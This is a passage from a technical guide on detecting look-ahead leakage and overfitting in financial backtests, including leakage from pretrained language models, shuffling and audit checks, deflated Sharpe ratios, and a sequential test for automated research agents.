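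Hiding company names is a common precaution, but Gao and colleagues describe it as only a partial remedy, because other details can still identify the event. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) masks the companies, measures how often the models identify them anyway, and preregisters a further test on news published after the models' release. Only that last test guarantees that the outcomes were not in the training data.

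### Models retrained for every year

Another solution is to train a separate model for each year, using only text available by then. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) trained twelve small language models with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used newer models to help write the examples that taught theirs to follow instructions, but a program kept only examples whose wording, apart from common linking words, came from that year's documents.

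The test used 61,290 stock headlines from 2014 to 2024. A strategy that bought stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each year's headlines went to the model trained up to the year before. The ratio rose to 3.65 when all the headlines went to the 2024 model. In this comparison, using the 2024 model throughout inflated the ratio by about 14%.

Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points of next-day return per standard deviation, with a t-statistic of 10.65. They split the 2024 model's signal into the clean model's signal and the difference between the two, then test whether the difference predicts returns. This test does not isolate look-ahead leakage, because two models given the same headline make different mistakes, so a second model's signal would usually add some information even if its training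 data were equally clean. Running the same regression with two clean models would show how much of the premium is due to later data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, asked the same question about models that forecast numbers instead of reading text, and mostly got the opposite answer. They used five versions of two time-series models, Chronos and TimesFM, which other researchers had trained from scratch on daily company returns. Each version had a separate model for every year, trained on data up to the end of that year. They forecast the excess return of the US stock market and 13 other markets over one, three, six and twelve months, starting in 2001.

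For return forecasts beginning in 2010, Chen and colleagues compared the clean model, trained through 2009, with models trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012. All of them received the same past returns as input. For the US market, the later models had larger average errors in 18 of 20 cases, which covered five versions and four horizons. The median loss in out-of-sample R² was 5.94 percentage points.

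Ordinary updating does not explain the loss. Replacing a two-year-old model with the clean one added a year of legitimate data and raised R² by 0.72 points on average, but moving one more year forward, so that the training data ran past the forecast origin, lowered it by 5.65 points. The later models also led to worse investment decisions. Their median certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the strategy, was 1.77 percentage points a year lower in the US and 2.14 lower elsewhere.

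The algebra shows why a model can change its forecasts without improving them. If $e$ is the clean forecast's error and $D$ is the change that the later model makes to the forecast, the reduction in squared error is

$$e^2 - (e-D)^2 = 2eD - D^2$$

The first term is positive only if the change corrects the error, and the second is a penalty that applies to every change. Let $r$ be the typical size of the changes relative to the errors and $\kappa$ the correlation between them, calculated without subtracting averages. The later model is more accurate only if $\kappa > r/2$. For the US market, $r$ was 0.273, so $\kappa$ had to exceed 0.137. It was -0.014, so the changes were large but essentially unrelated to the errors.

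The result depended on the training data. The figures above are for models trained on US companies. When trained on companies from around the world, the later models were slightly better for the US market, by a median of 1.37 points, and had smaller errors in 12 of 20 cases. Adding data on investment factors made the median negative again, at -3.64 points.

The clean models' own accuracy may be overstated. The smallest Chronos model had a one-month R² of 3.45% for the US market, about eight times what Campbell and Thompson found for a smoothed earnings yield. The standard error of such an estimate over about 23 years is about 2.2 points, so much of that R² may be luck. The models were also designed in 2024, even those whose training data end much earlier. Chen and colleagues do not establish why one extra year of data would do so much harm. They note that each year's model was trained independently,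 so the comparison measures the effect of swapping models, not of the added data alone.

A likely reason for the different results is that a headline names a company and an event, which lets a language model retrieve what happened next. A list of past returns has no name or date, so a time-series model has little to retrieve. This would also explain why later training data raised the Sharpe ratio in one study and lowered accuracy in the other, but neither study tested the explanation.

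Leakage from a pretrained model may not improve the analyst's result, so a lower score does not rule it out. She can avoid the problem by using a separate model for each year, trained only on data available by then, if such models exist. Otherwise, she can test only on months after the model's training data end. If those data end in December 2023 and returns run through December 2025, she has 24 months to test on, and an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 24 months has a standard error of about 0.7.

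## Checking a finished pipeline and counting repeated tests

A good test result is not evidence that a pipeline is free of the errors described so far, because any of them can produce one. Someone with the code and data can run four checks: change the future data and rerun, remove the signal and rerun, compare nested with full-sample selection, and test on data recorded after the work was finished. The first two checks do not reveal the real test score, so the analyst can repeat them freely before looking at it. None of the four corrects for the number of versions tried, which requires a record of the trials and a statistical correction.

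### Altering the future

The analyst picks a date, say 31 December 2012, and saves every feature value and forecast that her program produces for dates up to then. She replaces all later data with random numbers and reruns everything from the raw files with the same random seeds. The 97 forecasts from December 2004 to December 2012, and the nine feature lists behind them, should be exactly the same as before. The labels for October to December 2012 should change, because they cover returns in 2013.

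The pattern of a failure helps locate the leak. If she had ranked the features on the full sample, all nine lists could change. If a feature used a centred window, only the last few rows before the date would change. Zhang and colleagues used this check to confirm that their centred windows leaked and their clean version did not.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), in which a language model writes trading signals for Chinese stocks, adds a run with the later rows deleted instead of altered. Deleting rows helps catch indexing bugs. In Python, position −1 means the last element of a list, so a program that steps back one row too far at the start of the data reads the latest value without raising an error. Deletion also exposes steps that depend on the number of rows, such as a training window that covers the first 40% of the file.

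The check can miss leaks. In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, Xavier Fonseca tried it on 33 small pipelines with planted leaks, and it missed 18. Some leaks affected only dates between the sampled ones. Others passed a future value through a threshold, such as "buy if above 5", and the altered value fell on the same side of the threshold as the original, so the output did not change. Fonseca designed these cases to be hard, so 18 out of 33 is not a rate to expect in practice. But the check also missed a known leak in real weekly data because the leak did not show on any sampled date. The analyst should therefore repeat the check at every forecast origin and alter the data in several ways.

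Even then, passing the check does not prove that a pipeline has no leaks. Fonseca shows that if the date on which a value becomes available can depend on the data, a program can eventually find any leak, but no program can always confirm that a pipeline has none. For pipelines where these dates don't depend on the data, Fonseca wrote a checker that reads the pipeline's structure instead of comparing outputs. It caught all 33 leaks, but it also rejected 15 of 20 clean pipelines because it cannot detect when a calculation ignores or cancels out a future value.

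Altering later rows also leaves in place any hindsight already stored in earlier ones, such as the revised GDP figure in the January 2009 row, a list of surviving companies, predictors that researchers found in later data, or a language model's rating of old news.

### Removing the signal

The next check is to run the whole pipeline on returns that nobody could forecast. The analyst shuffles the monthly returns, rebuilds the labels and every price-based feature, and repeats all the preparation, ranking, tuning and fitting. She does this at least 100 times. One Sharpe ratio over 21 years has a standard error of 0.22, but averaging 100 independent runs reduces it to about 0.02, which makes even a small bias visible. If she had ranked 100 features on the full sample and kept ten, the average Sharpe ratio would be around 1.0 with one-month labels.

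Shuffling keeps the average return, so a strategy that mostly holds the index still earns the market's long-run gain. It also breaks up calm and turbulent periods. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, avoid both problems by multiplying all the returns on each date by the same random sign, positive or negative with equal probability. This preserves the sizes of the returns and their correlations across assets but makes their direction random.

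The order of the steps matters because shuffling only the finished label column can hide a leak. A centred average still contains next month's real return, but that return is no longer related to the label, so the check misses the leak. Simulations in *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package for diagnosing leakage, show a similar limitation. On data with no signal, a permutation test flagged pipelines with a look-ahead leak about as often as clean ones, in 6% to 10.5% of runs, because the leaked values in that design contained no information about the outcome.

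A common shortcut keeps the real forecasts and shuffles only the outcomes they are compared with. It is fast because it needs no refitting, but a significant result can't distinguish a leak from a real signal, since both make forecasts and outcomes related. In the *bioLeak* simulations with real signal, it often gave significant results even for pipelines without leaks.

Testing a pipeline on shuffled returns cannot detect hindsight in the list of predictors. Researchers chose those predictors for their relation to real returns, and shuffling removes that relation. For the same reason, the test cannot detect that a pretrained model has memorized the 2009 rally.

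### Nikolopoulos's audit

Nikolopoulos turned this check into a formal audit, in which the unchanged pipeline runs on simulated returns from five environments.

| Environment | Simulated returns | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent, with mean zero | Luck from trying many strategies |
| Switching volatility | Calm and turbulent spells, mean zero | Scaling that uses later volatility |
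| Bid-ask bounce | Unpredictable true returns, but recorded prices that tend to reverse | Trades at the wrong time or at unavailable prices |
| Single factor | One common movement plus noise, mean zero | Mistaking exposure to risk for skill |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves tend to follow large moves, mean zero | Unreliable significance tests |

A pipeline fails if its walk-forward t-statistic exceeds a simulated threshold in any environment. As written, the rule takes the threshold from the pipeline's own simulated results. Leakage would raise both the threshold and the t-statistic, so the threshold should come from a strategy known to be free of leakage. Nikolopoulos used random signals as this baseline when classifying the example strategies.

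The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which each of four of those strategies had a t-statistic beyond ±1.96. A clean strategy should exceed that threshold in about 5% of simulations in the walk-forward period.

| Strategy | White noise, selection period | White noise, walk-forward | Bid-ask bounce, walk-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Best of 100 noise signals | 99.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
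| Buying after falls, selling after rises | 5.6 | 4.1 | 100.0 |
| Using the next day's return | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The best of 100 noise signals passes because Nikolopoulos chose it on the selection period alone. The rule that buys after a price drop fails only where recorded prices reverse, so a white-noise test alone would have missed the problem. The leak in the last row is total foresight, which almost any check would find, so the table gives little evidence of how well the audit detects subtle leaks.

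Another experiment measured how the effect of luck grows with the number of trials. In each of 1,000 simulations, a researcher tries $K$ independent, worthless strategies on ten years of daily returns, keeps the one with the largest absolute t-statistic, and tests it on a separate walk-forward period.

| Strategies tried | Average t-value, selection period | Average t-value, walk-forward | Winner looks significant in selection period |
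|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100.0% |

The walk-forward values are averages of absolute t-statistics, which come to about 0.80 for pure noise, so the 0.82 reflects no remaining skill. Nikolopoulos measures the inflation as the difference between the two columns rather than their ratio, because the ratio becomes very large when the walk-forward value is near zero. The ratio varies even within the paper, which gives a median for 1,000 strategies of 5.12 in the text and 3.33 in a table.

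For independent strategies, the selection-period value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{2\ln(2K)}$$

This gives 3.26 for 100 strategies, somewhat above the simulated 2.79, because it leaves out smaller terms.

Correlated strategies give luck fewer chances. Nikolopoulos replaces $K$ with an effective number of trials,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of strategies $i$ and $j$. If all the correlations between different strategies are zero, this equals $K$, and if all are one, it equals 1. In a simulation with 500 strategies in ten groups of exact copies, the estimate was 10.09 and the winner's average t-value was 1.90, the same as for ten independent strategies.

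The adjustment works less well for strategies that are similar but not identical. With 500 strategies in a single group at a correlation of 0.8, the effective number was 1.6. That predicts a winning t-value of 1.01, but the simulated winners averaged 2.07. Picking the best of the analyst's 20 configurations by outer score adds about 0.13 to the Sharpe ratio, but if their correlations are 0.9, their effective number is about 1.2, which wrongly suggests there is nothing to correct.

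The effective number of independent tests can also be too low for flexible models. A search over 400 settings for boosted trees had an effective number of 2.93, but the winner's average t-value was 2.56, about what the best of 50 independent strategies would produce. One reason is that turning forecasts into trades makes them less alike. When Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 forecasts with correlations of 0.9, the effective number was 1.24, but it rose to 3.34 when the strategies traded only on very strong forecasts. The analyst should therefore compute the effective number from the strategies' returns and treat it as a lower limit.

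Nikolopoulos cautions that passing the audit shows that a pipeline avoids particular errors, not that it can make money. The audit also has almost no power to confirm rare signals. A weak effect that operated only after moves of more than three standard deviations was significant in 4.8% of simulations, no more often than noise. An effect three times as strong that operated after moves of more than one standard deviation was significant in 96.3%. Researchers could also tune a pipeline until it passes, so Nikolopoulos suggests that an auditor draw the simulation settings at random and keep the final ones private.

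### With and without nested selection

The analyst can measure the effect of selection by running three versions of her pipeline on the same 21 outer blocks, changing only the selection step. One version is fully nested, another ranks the features on the full sample, and a third ranks them inside each window but picks the configuration by outer score. She reports the Sharpe ratio and out-of-sample R² for all three, and uses the nested figures as her result.

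Suppose the Sharpe ratio is 0.3 with nested ranking and 1.2 with full-sample ranking. Most of the higher figure then depends on ranking features on the full sample instead of within the training data. Both versions trade in the same months, so if their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.10.

When some features work, only part of the gap is bias. Ranking on 432 months identifies the genuine predictors more reliably than ranking on 177, which explains part of the full-sample version's lead. The model she fits at the end of 2025 will also benefit somewhat from the longer sample, so the gap is an upper estimate of the optimism.

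Such comparisons sometimes show that a shortcut made almost no difference. Nikolopoulos forecast the daily volatility of SPY with a lasso and got an R² of 0.212 from random cross-validation, which breaks the time order, and 0.211 from a walk-forward test.

A small gap does not rule out other errors in the pipeline. If all three versions use a centred window that leaks future data, or a predictor list compiled with hindsight, all three scores will be high and close together.

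### Data recorded after the work was finished

Only data from after the pipeline is finished can rule out every form of hindsight at once. The analyst freezes the code, settings and data sources on a known date, publishes a cryptographic hash of them, and runs the pipeline unchanged on the months that follow. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

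Six months is too short to confirm an ordinary strategy, because the standard error of its annual Sharpe ratio is still about 1.4. An 80% chance of a significant result takes about

$$\left(\frac{2.8}{SR}\right)^2$$

years, where $SR$ is the true annual Sharpe ratio. That is about eight years for a ratio of 1 and 31 years for 0.5. The same formula gives the time needed to expose an exaggerated claim. If a paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 3 and the true value is zero, less than a year of new data will usually be enough to reject the claim.

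A poor result on new data does not show why the strategy failed. The original test may have leaked, or other investors may have learned of the predictor and traded its profit away, as McLean and Pontiff's results suggest. The check is also unreliable if a researcher freezes 20 strategies and later publishes only the ones that kept working, because the new months have then been used to select strategies.

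### When a nested test is used up

A nested test gives a fair score for one procedure tested once. Suppose an analyst's nested R² is −0.1%. She adds ten features, reruns the test, gets 0.3%, and reports it. Both versions respect the training windows at every step, but she kept the second because it scored better on 2005 to 2025, so those years became validation data. The same happens if she changes the starting date, drops a volatile market or switches models after seeing the outer score.

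Each version of the pipeline whose outer result someone has seen counts as a trial. The 20 configurations in the inner loop don't count, because no one saw their outer scores. If a researcher looks at ten versions with the same true Sharpe ratio, and their returns have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the highest observed Sharpe ratio will be about 0.24 too high on average.

For independent trials without any skill, Bailey and colleagues give the expected best annual Sharpe ratio over $y$ years as approximately

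$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-c)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $Z^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $c$ is about 0.577. With 45 trials over five years this comes to 1.0. Bailey and colleagues say that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. That overstates it, because 1.0 is the average. The chance that the best of 45 exceeds 1 is about 44%. Over the analyst's 21 years, about 25 independent versions are enough for the best worthless one to average 0.43, which is her threshold for significance.

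Holding out a final test period solves this only if she uses it once, because the result isn't adjusted for repeated attempts. She could leave 2021 to 2025 untouched until the end, but a five-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.45, so she could confirm only a very strong strategy.

### White's Reality Check

Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) asks whether the best of many strategies beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, describe the calculation. Let $p_i$ be the performance of strategy $i$, for example its average monthly return above the index, over $T$ months. The test statistic is that of the best strategy:

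$$\hat V = \sqrt{T}\,\max_i p_i$$

The researcher then draws many artificial histories by sampling months with replacement, usually in blocks of consecutive months, and uses the same months for every strategy. In each artificial history $b$, she recomputes the performances $p_i^{(b)}$ and then

$$V_b = \sqrt{T}\,\max_i\left(p_i^{(b)} - p_i\right)$$

Subtracting $p_i$ removes each strategy's actual record, so only chance variation remains. The p-value is the share of histories in which $V_b$ exceeds $\hat V$. If the analyst's best version beat the index by 0.3% a month, and chance alone produced a larger margin in 1,400 of 10,000 histories, the p-value is 0.14.

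Drawing the same months for every strategy preserves the correlations between strategies, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate an effective number of trials. But she needs the monthly returns of every strategy she tried, including the ones she abandoned. Nikolopoulos objects that in machine learning the number of strategies tried is often unknown, because the search adapts as it goes.

The Reality Check also loses power when the set includes very bad, volatile strategies. The subtraction treats them as if they matched the benchmark, so they can produce large lucky draws that a good strategy has to beat. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (2005) reduces this problem. A significant result means only that the best strategy beats the benchmark. A stepwise extension by Romano and Wolf identifies which other strategies also beat it.

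### Haircut and deflated Sharpe ratios

An analyst who has only the best strategy's record and the number of trials can still lower its Sharpe ratio to account for the number of trials. Koshiyama and Firoozye explain the "haircut" that Harvey and Liu proposed, which adjusts the p-value for the number of trials and then finds the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the adjusted p-value in a single test. In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a p-value of 0.0008. After 200 independent trials, the adjusted p-value is about 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32.

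The deflated Sharpe ratio takes a different route, comparing the winner with the best result that luck would be expected to produce. Da Costa and Gebbie (2020), in *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading*, used it to judge neural networks that traded South African shares. It needs the number of independent trials $N$ and the variance $V$ of the Sharpe ratios across trials. The benchmark is

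$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-c)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

and the deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are the skewness and tail measures from the earlier standard-error formula, and all Sharpe ratios are monthly. The result is between 0 and 1, and the usual requirement is at least 0.95.

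Suppose the analyst's best version has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 (0.217 a month) over 252 months, and its returns have a skewness of −0.5 and a tail measure of 5. The annual Sharpe ratios of all her versions have a standard deviation of 0.25 (0.072 a month). With ten independent trials, the bracket equals 1.57, so the benchmark is 0.114 a month, or 0.39 a year. The numerator is (0.217 − 0.114) × √251, or 1.63, and the denominator is 1.07. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore $\Phi(1.52)$, or 0.94, just short of the requirement.

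| Independent trials | Benchmark, annual Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The same track record can therefore look nearly certain or quite weak, depending on how many versions the analyst tried, which only she knows. The variance of the Sharpe ratios is just as easy to get wrong. If she forgot her worst versions, the remaining ratios lie closer together, and the benchmark is too low. When versions resemble each other, the number of independent trials is a matter of judgment. Da Costa and Gebbie estimated it with an algorithm that groups similar trials.

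The deflated Sharpe ratio is strictly a confidence level, though they describe it as the likelihood that the true Sharpe ratio is positive. A value of 0.94 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the benchmark would do worse than the observed record 94% of the time.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Instead of correcting the winner's score, a researcher can test the habit of picking winners. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the 2017 paper that called single hold-outs unreliable, does this by choosing the best strategy on half of the history and checking how it ranks on the other half. The steps are:

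1. Put the monthly returns of all the trials in a table, with one row per month and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. The analyst's 252 months could form 12 blocks of 21 months.
3. Take every way of choosing half of the blocks. Six out of 12 gives 924 splits.
4. In each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on the chosen half.
5. Rank that trial among all the trials on the other half.
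6. Report the share of splits in which it ranks below the median.

If all the trials are worthless and independent, this share is about 50% on average, because the winner's rank on the other half is random. If one trial is much better than the rest, the share is close to zero. The same splits also give the chance that the winner loses money on the other half and how far its performance falls.

Koshiyama and Firoozye dispute the inventors' claim that the method preserves the time dependence in returns, because it rearranges the blocks and many splits choose a strategy on later years and test it on earlier ones. They also object that the splits reuse the same blocks, which makes the results highly correlated and undermines standard errors and significance tests.

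Da Costa and Gebbie still favour the method because it needs no hold-out period, so readers don't have to trust that a researcher left one untouched, and because its two halves are the same size, which makes their Sharpe ratios easier to compare. Neither advantage answers the objections about time order and overlap. Time order matters less when the returns come from a walk-forward test, because the method only rearranges finished returns and never refits a model on later data. Overlap is a more serious problem. The analyst's 924 splits all come from one 21-year history, so she should not read a result of 20% as clearly better than one of 35%.

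A larger limitation is that the method compares trials only with each other. It can give a low probability of overfitting for a set of strategies that all lose money, provided the same one always loses least. It can also miss leakage from selecting features on the full sample. Suppose a strategy uses the ten best of 100 noise features, ranked on all 252 months. Those features correlate with returns by chance over the whole period, so the strategy will usually beat strategies without leakage in both halves. The probability of overfitting would then be low even though the strategy is worthless. The method should therefore follow the checks for leakage and cannot replace them.

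### Research agents that never stop testing

These corrections assume the search has ended. But an automated research agent may propose a rule, watch its results every day, drop it, and propose another, with no final list of trials. Benhamou and colleagues designed a test called Promote that stays valid throughout such a search.

Promote works like a bet against the claim that a rule has no edge. The statistical account for each rule starts at 1. After each period $s$, the rule's return after costs, scaled and limited to between −1 and 1, becomes a score $Y_s$, and the account grows or shrinks:

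$$E_t = \prod_{s \le t} (1 + \lambda Y_s)$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Benhamou and colleagues average the accounts for five fixed bet sizes, so nobody can choose the best one afterwards. If the rule never has a positive expected score, the account isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it runs. An ordinary t-test doesn't have this limit, so someone who checks it every day will eventually see a significant result by chance.

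A separate lifetime budget accounts for the number of rules tested. Each rule receives a share $\pi$ of this budget, and the shares can never add up to more than one. The agent may promote a rule only when the rule's account reaches $1/(0.05\,\pi)$, which is 480 for 24 rules with equal shares. The chance of ever promoting any worthless rule is then at most 5%, provided that the account counts only returns recorded after the rule was registered, any change to a rule makes it a new rule with its own share, and dropping a rule does not return its share to the budget.

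To test this, Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 research programs. In each one, an agent watched 32 series of coin flips and registered the ones with the best recent records, usually about ten. The table shows how often a program promoted at least one worthless rule.

| Procedure | Programs with a false promotion |
|---|---|
| Repeated ordinary tests at the 5% level | 93.07% |
| A threshold of 20 for every rule, without a shared budget | 18.40% |
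| Promote, with a shared budget | 1.77% |

Promotion can take years. Another simulation, based on daily returns from January 2015 to May 2026, added an artificial edge to one of 24 trading rules. An edge worth 28.8% a year always led to promotion, but typically after more than four years. At 14.4% a year, Promote found the rule in 70.1% of simulations, typically after about nine years, and at 4.8% it never did. The wait grows fairly slowly as rules are added. With 1,000 equally funded rules instead of 24, the threshold rises to 20,000, and the logarithm of the account, which determines the waiting time, has to grow about 1.6 times as much.

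On the real returns, Promote accepted none of the 24 rules, which were calendar patterns such as trading in January or on Mondays. The highest account reached 1.93. Repeated ordinary tests promoted a January rule in 2016 that went on to lose money over the whole period. One market history can't show how often either method is right. Only the coin-flip simulation tested an agent that keeps inventing rules, because the replay used 24 rules fixed in advance.

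A promotion also means only that a rule probably had an edge at some time since its registration, not that the edge still exists. The guarantee fails if future information enters through revised data, lists of surviving companies or a pretrained model, as Benhamou and colleagues warn.

### What a paper must disclose

A reader without the code can run none of these checks, so the paper has to supply what they would need:

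- the forecast origin, the horizon, the price at which each trade takes place, and the trading costs;
- the date on which each data value became available, and whether the data include later revisions or only surviving companies;
- where each candidate predictor came from and when it became public, and the end of the training data for any pretrained model;
- the rows used for each step, including data preparation, feature ranking, tuning and fitting, and the rows purged between training and test;
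- every version whose outer test result anybody saw, including abandoned ones, with its monthly returns;
- the pooled test result with its standard error, next to the past average return or the always-up rule;
- the results on data without signal, and the scores with and without nested selection;
- the date on which the researchers froze the code, and all results on data recorded after it.
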